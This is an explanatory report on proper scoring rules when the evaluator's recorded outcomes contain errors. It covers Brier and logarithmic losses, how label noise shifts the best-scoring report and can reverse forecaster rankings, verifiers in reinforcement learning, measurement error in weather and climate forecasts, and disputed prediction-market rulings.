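# Proper scoring rules when the evaluator makes mistakes

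## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probability forecast. It takes the probability someone stated and the outcome an evaluator recorded, and returns a number. A forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" gets one score if the evaluator records rain and another if the evaluator records a dry day. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to state the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse on average. Meteorologists use such rules to compare forecasts, economists use them to get people to report what they believe, and engineers use them to train statistical models. Because the score depends on the recorded outcome, if a clerk sometimes enters the wrong outcome or a program marks a right answer wrong, forecasters get the best average score by predicting what will be recorded,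 including the mistakes.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau worried that scoring systems were distorting the forecasts they were used to grade. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes how a forecaster could "hedge" by choosing a forecast for the score it would earn, since it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to analyse the weather. Brier proposed asking for probabilities and averaging the squared gaps between them and what happened, so that a perfect score is zero. On ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, and 0.44 by saying 20%. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the original score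 runs from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes-or-no events counts only the "yes" side and is half as large.

### Expected score and properness

The recorded outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and r is the reported probability of yes. A scoring rule assigns a loss S(r, y), and lower is better. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), flip the sign and use rewards instead, which makes no substantive difference.

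Nobody knows y when making the forecast, so what matters is the expected score, the average loss over the possible outcomes. If the recorded outcome is yes with probability q, the report r has expected loss

q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every q, reporting r = q minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if, for every q, r = q is the only report that does so. John McCarthy first stated this condition clearly in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

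Two strictly proper rules are the most common in practice. The Brier loss is (r − y)². The logarithmic loss is −log r if the recorded outcome is yes and −log(1 − r) if it is no, so it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome.

The proof for the Brier loss takes one line of algebra. The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

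The last term does not depend on the report. It is the loss due to uncertainty about the outcome, which no forecaster who knows only q can avoid. The first term penalizes the distance between r and q, and is zero only at r = q. For the logarithmic loss, the slope of the expected loss in r is (r − q)/(r(1 − r)). This is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it, so r = q is again the only minimum.

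The derivation uses only one fact about the world, how often the evaluator records "yes". Here q is the distribution of the recorded outcome, whether or not the record matches what happened. Brier did not need to distinguish recorded outcomes from actual ones, because he assumed, in defining the score, that the record showed whether it rained.

If q is what the forecaster believes about the record, strict properness means that a forecaster who wants a low expected loss, and has no other stake in the report, does best by reporting q honestly. If q is instead the actual frequency, then over many cases a forecaster who knows the right frequency will have a lower average loss than one who has it wrong. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set both results as exercises, and the same inequality proves both.

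### Rules that pay for the wrong report

Properness is easy to lose. Consider absolute error, |r − y|, which looks like a harmless cousin of the Brier loss. Its expected value is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + r(1 − 2q),

a straight line in r. A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so the best report is 1 whenever q is above one half and 0 whenever q is below it. The table gives expected losses when the record says yes with probability 0.7.

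| Report | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so absolute error rewards false certainty. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, relate this case to the more familiar misclassification rate, which counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half. That measure is proper because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because the same forecaster could report 0.51 or 0.99 and expect the same score.

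Small practical adjustments can also make a scoring rule improper. The logarithmic loss is infinite when the forecaster called the recorded outcome impossible, so implementers often cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains a language model to forecast events, considers a version that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and shows that this version is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has one chance in 2,000. If the event happens, the capped penalty is the same whether the forecaster reported 1 in 2,000 or zero. If it does not happen, a report of zero scores slightly better. The forecaster therefore has a reason to report zero instead of its true belief. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, so it needs no such cap.

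An honest forecaster's expected loss can be plotted as a curve against q. For the Brier loss, the curve is an arch, q(1 − q), highest at one half. The expected loss of a fixed report r is linear in q, so its plot is a straight line. Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem, in its yes-or-no form and leaving aside technicalities at 0 and 1, says that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the honest curve is an arch with no straight segments and the line for each report r is tangent to it at q = r. Each tangent lies above the arch except at the point of contact, so any report other than q has a higher expected loss. Absolute error also has an arch, 2q(1 − q), the same one as Brier's original two-sided score. But the lines for its reports cut through the arch, and wherever a line runs below it, a dishonest report has a lower expected loss than an honest one.

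Multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the recorded outcome, does not change the best report. Strictly proper rules that differ in other ways all rank the perfect forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. For example, suppose the record shows an event 1% of the time, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 3%. The Brier loss favours the first, whose report is closer to 1%. The logarithmic loss favours the second, because it penalises the first heavily on the rare occasions when the event occurs. Choosing a rule for imperfect forecasters is therefore partly a decision about which mistakes matter.

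### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration is only one part of a good score. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

The average Brier loss exactly equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The first two terms are calculated by grouping cases by the stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the recorded outcome is yes in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those group frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the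 overall frequency times one minus that frequency, and it is the same for every forecaster.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ada forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every day. Ben identifies five days when it cannot rain and forecasts 0 for those and 0.6 for the other five, three of which are wet. Cleo identifies the same two groups but forecasts 0.1 and 0.8.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average Brier loss |
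|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.145 |

Ada and Ben are both calibrated, but Ben is far more accurate, as measured by average loss. Cleo is miscalibrated at both of the probabilities she uses, yet her average loss is still well below Ada's. Brier pointed out in 1950 that knowing stated and observed probabilities match does not tell you how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Every entry in the table comes from recorded outcomes, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated to the record even when the record contains errors.

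### Who forecasts, and who keeps the record

The forecaster can be a person, such as a meteorologist or a member of the public on a forecasting site. Two large sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, use the Brier and logarithmic scores respectively. The forecaster can also be a classifier, a program that assigns a probability to each possible label for an image or a medical record. Training a classifier usually means adjusting its parameters to minimize its average loss on past examples. With the logarithmic loss, this is the standard statistical method of maximum likelihood. A language model can also be the forecaster. *AlphaBet* uses the negative of the Brier loss as its model's reward, so a higher reward means a better forecast.

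The evaluator is whatever supplies y. In the simplest case it is an answer key. It may also be a human judge or a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. It may also be a verifier, a program or model that marks an AI system's answer right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they do. Some compare a final answer with a reference, some run the submitted program against tests, and some are language models acting as judges.

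Verifiers matter because of a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to one question, and a verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. An update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In the basic version, the policy submits an answer without a probability, so properness does not apply, but training still pushes up the average score that the verifier records.

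### Errors in the record

In this report, "truth" means what happened, and "label" means what the evaluator recorded. For an AI system's answer, the truth is whether the answer meets the standard its designers had in mind, and choosing that standard takes some thought. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps should count as wrong, and a verifier makes an error if it accepts that answer.

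A label can be wrong because the answer key is wrong or because the answer was compared with the key incorrectly, as when a string-matching program rejects "0.5" because its key has "1/2". *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes these two errors, and describes comparison errors as often fixable and wrong keys as the lasting problem. This view is easier to accept when a string-matching program makes the comparison than when a language model acts as judge.

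Whatever their source, two numbers summarise the errors. The false-positive rate, a, is the chance that the label says yes when the truth is no. The false-negative rate, b, is the chance that the label says no when the truth is yes. A truly positive case gets a yes label with probability 1 − b, and a truly negative one with probability a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, true positives get a yes 80% of the time and true negatives 10% of the time, so J = 0.7. With perfect labels the difference would be 1, and in that sense J is the share of the true signal that survives in the label. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, read the scale this way: at J = 1 the evaluator is perfect, at J = 0 its labels carry no information about the truth, and below zero they point the wrong way.

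J doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. An evaluator whose only error is accepting 30% of bad answers has J = 0.7, and so does one whose only error is rejecting 30% of good answers. A high J also doesn't mean that a yes label is likely to be right. If a = 0.05 and b = 0, then J is 0.95. But if only one case in a hundred is truly positive, the evaluator gives about five false yes labels for every correct one, so only about one yes label in six is right.

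Both rates, a and b, are averages, so they can hide a pattern in the errors. Here, an error is random if its probability depends only on the truth, and systematic if its probability also depends on the particular case or on what the forecaster or model submitted. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, studies random errors, where each label flips independently with a probability fixed by its true class. A rain gauge that jams on one wet day in ten, however hard it rains, makes random errors, while one that misses drizzle makes systematic errors. A verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword also makes systematic errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a verifier this fault, among others, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. If errors are random, a and b stay the same when the submissions change, but if errors are systematic,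 a and b describe only the batch of cases on which they were measured. For example, if a model starts using the keyword more often, the false-positive rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed.

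## What is the best report when outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly?

Suppose the evaluator's errors are random, so that the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b are the same for every case. Let p be the honest probability, the one the forecaster gives to the event actually happening. The label can come out as yes in two ways. Either the event happens and the evaluator records it correctly, which has probability p(1 − b), or it does not happen and the evaluator wrongly records a yes, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives the probability of a yes label:

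q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + Jp,

where J = 1 − a − b. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula and its inverse, p = (q − a)/J.

Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore q, and a forecaster who reports p scores worse on average. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, makes the same point about weather forecasts. When observers make errors, proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth.

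Switching to another strictly proper rule does not help, because q is the best report under all of them. The Brier and logarithmic losses, for example, penalise a wrong report by different amounts but have the same best report. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that if label errors leave a loss function's best report unchanged, that loss function is not strictly proper. Absolute error is one such loss function when the two error rates are equal and below one half. Its best report is then the same as with perfect labels, but that report is 0 or 1, not the honest probability. A later section covers the alternative of building a and b into the score.

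### How far the best report moves

The table shows the best reports when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so that J = 0.7.

| Honest probability p | Best report q | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.135 | +0.085 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The best report always lies between a and 1 − b, which here is between 0.1 and 0.8. A forecaster who is certain of rain should say 80%, because the evaluator will miss the rain one time in five.

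Setting q = p in the formula shows that the best report equals the forecaster's belief only when p = a/(a + b), which is 1/3 here. At that probability the two kinds of error cancel out. Out of 30 such cases, the 20 that are truly negative produce two false yes labels and the 10 that are truly positive produce two false no labels, so the evaluator still records 10 yes labels. For any other belief, the best report lies closer to 1/3, with the distance multiplied by J. A forecaster who believes 0.9 is about 0.57 above 1/3 and should report a number about 0.40 above it.

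Even fairly low error rates matter for confident forecasts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later decides automatically how each one turned out. An expert forecaster checked 100 of these decisions and found four wrong, from which the paper estimates an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If both a and b were 4.9%, a forecaster who was 99% sure of an event would do best to report about 94%.

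When the two error rates are equal, the errors are called symmetric, and the best report for a belief of one half is also one half. For any other belief, the best report is closer to one half than the belief itself, so a forecaster who gives it looks less confident than they are, but the errors don't favour either answer.

If J = 0, then q = a whatever p is. For example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the evaluator records yes 30% of the time whether or not the event happens. The best report is 30% for every case, so nobody can work out p from it.

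If J is negative, the best report falls as the belief rises. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, J is −0.3, so someone who believes 0.9 should report 0.43 and someone who believes 0.1 should report 0.67. An evaluator who discovers this can swap every recorded yes and no, which changes the error rates to 0.3 and 0.4 and J to +0.3. Labels with a known negative J are therefore more useful than labels with J = 0.

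### What honesty costs

The cost of honesty is the expected loss from reporting p minus the expected loss from reporting q. For the Brier loss, the algebra of the previous section gives it directly: it is (p − q)². For the logarithmic loss it is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Both costs are zero when p = q and positive otherwise. In the worked case, using natural logarithms, they are:

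| Honest probability p | Best report q | Cost under Brier loss | Cost under logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.451 |
| 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.886 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, the extra loss from reporting p instead of q is at most the larger of a² and b², because the gap between p and q is largest at one end of the scale, where it is a (at p = 0) or b (at p = 1). Under the logarithmic score, the extra loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. The evaluator still records "no" for one true event in five, however sure the forecaster is, and each of those labels brings a penalty of −log(1 − p). Near certainty, each further nine in the forecast (0.99, 0.999, 0.9999) adds a little under half a point to the average loss. The loss also grows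 without limit as p approaches 0 if a is above zero.

The logarithmic loss therefore gives forecasters a strong reason to avoid extreme reports, even when those reports are right. The best report is the same under the Brier loss, but the incentive to give it is much weaker, and a forecaster who cares about telling the truth might accept an extra loss of 0.04.

### Why yes-or-no decisions can survive

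Often a forecast only has to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether an event is more likely than not. As long as J is positive, q rises whenever p rises, so the errors don't change the order of the cases. They can, however, put the cutoff between no and yes in the wrong place.

With symmetric errors, q is 0.5 when p is 0.5, and otherwise p and q are on the same side of 0.5. A classifier that predicts the more likely label therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if the error rate varies from case to case, as long as both kinds of error have the same probability, below 0.5, within each case.

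Unequal error rates shift the boundary between answering yes and answering no. Natarajan and colleagues show that q is above one half exactly when p is above (1/2 − a)/J, which is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571, in the worked case. An event with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.571 is more likely than not to happen, but the evaluator is more likely than not to record that it didn't. These are close calls, since at p = 0.55 answering no is wrong 55% of the time and answering yes 45%. If the error rates are known, moving the threshold for q to (1 + a − b)/2 corrects the shift. Here that threshold is 0.45, the best report for someone who believes the probability is 0.5.

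Many decisions have a threshold other than one half, because one mistake is worse than the other. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to such decisions. If the right rule is to act when p is above t, the matching rule for q is to act when it is above a + Jt. For these decisions, the threshold shifts even when the two error rates are equal. Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose risk is above 10%, and both error rates are 20%. The best reports all lie between 20% and 80%, so a doctor who reads them as risks will treat everybody. The correct threshold for these reports is 26%.

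Experiments also show that models trained with some wrong labels can make good decisions but give poor probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points, once with correct labels and once after flipping 20% of them. On correctly labelled test points, the first network was 99.2% accurate and the second 98.4%, but the second network's probabilities were clearly less certain. In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, on nine small datasets with corrupted labels. The forests still ranked cases well, scoring a randomly chosen true positive above a randomly chosen true negative about 90% of the time on average. But they were poorly calibrated, with an average gap between stated probability and true frequency of about 16 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and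 20 points when 20% were. Random forests can be miscalibrated even with clean labels, so the wrong labels may not explain the whole gap.

### More than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes, two error rates are no longer enough. The noise matrix T has one row for each truth and one column for each label, and the entry T_ij is the probability that the evaluator records label j when the truth is i. If p_i is the honest probability of outcome i, the best report for label j is

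q_j = Σ_i p_i T_ij, or q = Tᵀp in matrix form.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) uses this form for image and text classifiers. With two outcomes, it reduces to q = a + Jp, where J is the determinant of the matrix. If the matrix has no inverse, which with two outcomes means J = 0, two different beliefs can have the same best report.

Take a weather station that records dry days and rain correctly but enters 30% of snowy days as rain.

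| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest probability | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Best report | 0.20 | 0.485 | 0.315 |

Snow is the most likely weather, but the station is most likely to record rain. The best report therefore gives rain the highest probability, even though the station records each kind of weather correctly far more often than not.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that the most likely label matches the most likely truth for every possible belief if and only if two conditions hold. The errors must be symmetric, which for several outcomes means that the chance of an error is the same whatever the truth and that errors fall evenly on all the wrong labels. The correct label must also remain more likely than any single wrong one. With ten outcomes, this second condition holds as long as the evaluator is wrong in less than 90% of cases. If 80% of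 labels are wrong, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong one about 9% of the time, so a classifier with enough data can still pick the right answer. But the best report for an outcome that is certain is then 20%, so the report can't be used as the probability of that outcome.

Human errors are rarely so even, but they also often leave decisions unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten categories that ordinary people had relabelled. In the worst version, about 40% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier trained on those labels, with no allowance for errors, identified 95.7% of test photographs correctly. Its inputs were image features that another model had learned without labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the errors changed the most likely label for at most about 4% of the photographs.

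### Forecasters who adjust and models that drift

A person and a trained model can both end up reporting q, but for different reasons. A strategic forecaster believes p but calculates q and reports it because the score rewards q. They don't need to know the exact error rates, because the average rates they expect are enough to calculate q. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) studies a setting with strategic forecasters in which the person who designs the payments sees only an error-prone copy of the outcome but knows its error rates.

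This adjustment makes forecasts hard to interpret unless the reader knows which forecasters have adjusted. A report of 0.73 could come from a strategic forecaster who believes 0.9 or from an honest one who believes 0.73. If everyone adjusts and the reader knows the error rates, the inverse formula recovers the belief: (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9. But applied to an honest report of 0.9, the same formula gives about 1.14, which is not a probability.

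A model can learn to predict the recorded labels without knowing the error rates. Under the Brier or logarithmic loss, training on average lowers a stated probability that is above the frequency of yes labels and raises one that is below it. Suppose a model starts with the correct probability, 0.9, for a group of similar cases, but the evaluator records yes for only 73% of them. Training then pulls the model down to 0.73. The model may no longer contain anything that corresponds to 0.9, so asking for its real opinion may not recover that number. Human forecasters may change their reports if told that the evaluator will now correct for its errors, but a model's reports change only if someone alters its training or adjusts its outputs afterwards.

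More data of the same kind brings the model closer to q, not to p. With too little data, a large network can memorise individual labels instead of learning q. In Olmin and Lindsten's experiments with handwritten digits, networks trained with the logarithmic loss fitted almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, while their accuracy on clean test images fell. Toner and Storkey (2023) point out in *Label Noise* that a training loss well below the best possible forecaster's average loss suggests that the model has memorised errors. If the true classes are perfectly separable and 40% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, that forecaster's average logarithmic loss is about 0.673.

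Engineers can cause the same drift when they try to improve calibration. Recalibration adjusts a finished model's probabilities to match the labels in a fresh set of cases. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tried this on several datasets with simulated labelling errors. On a dataset of mortgage records, recalibration increased the average error in the models' probabilities from 6.4 to 11.4 percentage points. When they first corrected the labels for estimated error rates, the average error fell to 0.8 points. They also tested the human labels in CIFAR-10N, sorted into animals and vehicles. Recalibration cut the gap between the model's probabilities and the averaged human answers from 2.8 points to less than half a point, but widened the gap to the dataset's original labels.

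## Can errors in the record make the worse forecaster win?

Errors in the record can make the worse forecaster win because, in practice, they raise some forecasters' losses more than others'. If they raised every forecaster's loss by the same amount, the ranking would not change. This matters because people often use scores to compare forecasters, as when a weather service chooses between two models or a forecasting site ranks its members.

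Suppose again that a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and take a long run of events that each have a true probability of 0.9. Dan reports 0.9 every time, Eve reports 0.7 and Finn reports 0.5. The table gives their expected losses with a correct record and with a record containing these errors.

| Forecaster | Brier loss, correct record | Brier loss, with errors | Logarithmic loss, correct record | Logarithmic loss, with errors |
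|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan (0.9) | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.699 |
| Eve (0.7) | 0.130 | 0.198 | 0.441 | 0.585 |
| Finn (0.5) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Dan reports the exact probability and comes first under both rules when the record is correct. When the record contains errors, Eve beats him under both rules. Finn also beats him under the logarithmic loss, although Finn's forecast is the one a person with no information might give.

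Each time the evaluator records yes, Dan gains 0.08 on Eve, because his Brier loss is 0.01 and hers is 0.09. Each time it records no, Eve gains 0.32 on him, because her loss is 0.49 and his is 0.81. To stay ahead, Dan needs more than four yes labels for every no, which means more than 80% yes. The events happen 90% of the time, but the evaluator records yes only 73% of the time. Eve is ahead more than nine times in ten after 100 events, and she is almost certain to be ahead after 1,000.

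### Which forecasters benefit from the errors

Under the Brier loss, the report closer to the frequency of yes labels wins, so the 80% that Dan needs is the midpoint between his report and Eve's. Errors therefore reverse the order of two reports when their midpoint lies between the true probability p and the label probability q. A forecaster who reports p loses to every report between p and 2q − p, which here are 0.9 and 0.56. Someone who reports 0.57 beats Dan on the labels, even though their loss against the truth is more than twice his.

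Even low error rates can reverse the order of very confident forecasters. Suppose both rates are 4.9%, the overall error rate estimated for the automatic question resolver in the previous section, and an event has a true probability of 0.99. A forecaster who reports 0.9 then has a lower expected loss than one who reports 0.99. The margin is 0.044 under the logarithmic loss but only about 0.0005 under the Brier loss, and it would take thousands of questions to show the Brier difference reliably. With a correct record, the better forecaster's lead would be clear after a few dozen.

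Most comparisons cover events with many different probabilities. If two forecasters report r and s for the same event, errors in the record change the gap between their expected Brier losses by

2(r − s)(p − q),

where a positive number counts against the first forecaster. For Dan and Eve this is 2 × 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.068, which turns his lead of 0.04 into a deficit of 0.028. The effect on the whole comparison is the average of this quantity over all the events.

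The errors therefore help forecasters whose reports lie on the same side of the truth as q, not bad forecasters in general. When J and both error rates are positive, these are usually underconfident forecasters. If one forecaster copies another's reports and adds random noise, the changes cancel out on average and the noisy forecaster still loses.

The mix of events also matters. Suppose half the events have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Dan reports both correctly, while Eve reports 0.7 and 0.3. With the same error rates as before, Eve wins. But if nine in ten events have a true probability of 0.1, Dan wins, because the evaluator's errors change the best report less for those events and Eve's 0.3 is too high even as a forecast of the labels.

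### Improvements that the scores don't show

Ferro identifies this reversal as one of two problems with using ordinary proper scores on error-prone observations. The other is that scores change with the quality of the observations, which makes it hard to tell whether forecasts have improved.

For example, suppose that a forecaster predicts events with a true probability of 0.9 for two years. In the first year the forecaster reports 0.6, the record is correct, and the average Brier loss is 0.18. In the second year the forecaster has learned to report 0.9, but the evaluator now misses one in eight of the events that occur, and the average loss is again 0.18. Scored against what actually happened, the loss has halved to 0.09, but anyone who looks only at the recorded scores will conclude that the forecaster learned nothing. Conversely, if a weather service replaces faulty instruments, its scores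 may improve even though its forecasts haven't.

Ferro's examples, which also illustrate a proposed correction to the scores, include forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft. Both are hard to observe, because some tornadoes go unseen and much of the evidence about icing comes from pilots, who report it when they encounter it and are sometimes wrong. An earlier paper, *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, warns that ignoring errors in tornado and icing reports gives a misleading picture of how good the forecasts are.

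In *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, Pocernich compares an index of icing risk with pilots' reports from the winter of 2003, using information from research aircraft as the more reliable standard.

### Forecasts of temperatures and other quantities

Many forecasts give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Suppose the true temperature follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with variance 4, and the thermometer adds an independent random error with mean zero and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the readings have variance 5.

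For a normal forecast with the correct mean and variance v, the expected logarithmic loss is

½ log v + V/(2v) + ½ log 2π,

where V is the variance of whatever the evaluator compares the forecast with. Its slope in v is (v − V)/(2v²), so the best choice is v = V. Against the true temperatures, the best forecast has variance 4. Against the readings it has variance 5, and any forecast with a variance between 4 and about 6.3 beats the correct one.

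The correct forecast also looks overconfident. Its 90% range extends about 3.3 degrees on either side of the mean, and about 86% of the readings fall inside it. A forecaster who saw that figure and didn't know about the thermometer's errors would widen the range and make the forecast worse.

*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) gives an example of the same effect, with a true variance of 2 and an observed variance of 3. It compares a perfect forecast with one whose mean is off by 0.5 and whose variance is 4 instead of 2. Under the logarithmic loss, the perfect forecast's expected lead is 0.128 when both are scored against the truth, but only 0.003 when they are scored against the observations. The perfect forecast still does better on average, but by so little that either forecast could come first in a small sample.

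Bessac and Naveau add that measurement error can matter more for short-range forecasts, because these have smaller errors. In the thermometer example, the best-scoring variance is 25% too large. If a better forecasting method reduced the uncertainty about the true temperature to a variance of 1, the best-scoring variance with the same thermometer would be 2, which is 100% too large.

Measurement errors can make the best-scoring forecast too narrow as well as too wide. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) also studies errors that multiply the true value, a model suited to quantities such as rainfall. These errors can make the observations less variable than the truth. For instance, a gauge that catches only 80% of the rain records amounts with 64% of the true variance, so the best-scoring forecast is too narrow and its mean is too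 low.

Different scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even when the record is correct. To show that errors in the record changed a ranking, an analyst therefore has to apply the same rule to the true outcomes and the recorded ones.

### Evidence from seasonal forecasts and survival studies

Climate scientists can choose among several records of sea-surface temperature, built from different mixtures of ship, buoy and satellite data. Bellprat, Massonnet and colleagues, in *Uncertainty propagation in observational references to climate model scales*, examined how this affects the measured quality of seasonal forecasts. They took forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the part of the Pacific that scientists use to track El Niño. They recalculated the correlation between forecasts and observations many times, either adding random errors to one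 record or drawing each year's value from one of four records.

Uncertainty about the observations contributed about 20% of the uncertainty in the measured correlation in the summer months, and about 50% in the first month of the forecast, when the forecasts were most accurate. The short record, which began in 1992, contributed more uncertainty overall. In a worldwide analysis, Bellprat and colleagues estimated that observation errors lowered the correlation by 0.2 or more in some regions.

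These results show that the choice of record can change a forecast's measured quality, but they come from one forecasting system, so they don't show that it can change which of two systems scores higher. Rankings by correlation are also harder to reverse than rankings by the Brier or logarithmic loss, because random errors unrelated to the forecasts lower every forecast's expected correlation by the same proportion. Over a long enough record, the order therefore stays the same. With fewer than 20 summers to compare, though, the choice of record could plausibly determine which of two systems of similar quality ranks higher.

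Because errors in the observations lower the scores of good forecasts, scientists can also use forecasts to test the observations. Massonnet, Bellprat and colleagues (2016), in *Using climate models to estimate the quality of global observational data sets*, did this by comparing four records of sea-surface temperature with forecasts from many climate models. If many forecasts agree better with one record than with another, the first probably contains less error. This inference is weaker if the record and the forecasts share errors.

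A worse forecast can win in simulated medical data with incomplete records. Studies of how long patients survive often have such records, because a patient who leaves the study is known only to have survived until then. Some scores use the forecast being evaluated to fill in the missing data, so a forecaster can influence the outcome used for grading. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) tests such scores in four simulated settings where the true distribution is known, and finds that they can rank a worse forecast above the true distribution.

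One of the simulation's settings includes forecasts designed to exploit the flaw. Against complete outcomes, the best of them has a loss of 4.82, compared with 2.62 for the true distribution. But such a forecast can rank first when the score uses the forecast itself to fill in missing outcomes. The paper's proposed scores, which treat missing outcomes the same way for every forecast, ranked the true distribution first in all four settings.

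### Disputed rulings in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay one dollar if someone rules that the answer to a question is yes, and nothing if they rule that it is no. The ruling may be wrong, so the price can differ from the probability of the event, although many readers take 70 cents to mean a 70% chance. If a trader is 90% sure that an event will happen and expects the error rates used above, the contract is worth 73 cents to them. A trader who ignored the errors would value it at 90 cents, and if they bought it for 80 cents they would lose seven cents on average.

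Two disputes in 2026 on Polymarket, a large prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, show why traders have to think about the ruling. The first concerned a $345 million market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but that the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Anonymous holders of a crypto token would decide the outcome, and nine of them controlled half the voting power. A trader who knew exactly what the two governments had agreed could still lose money by misjudging how those nine would interpret "permanent".

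The Iran dispute is hard to include in a false-positive or false-negative rate because people disagreed about what the question meant. Until someone settles whether an interim agreement counts, there is no agreed answer to check the ruling against.

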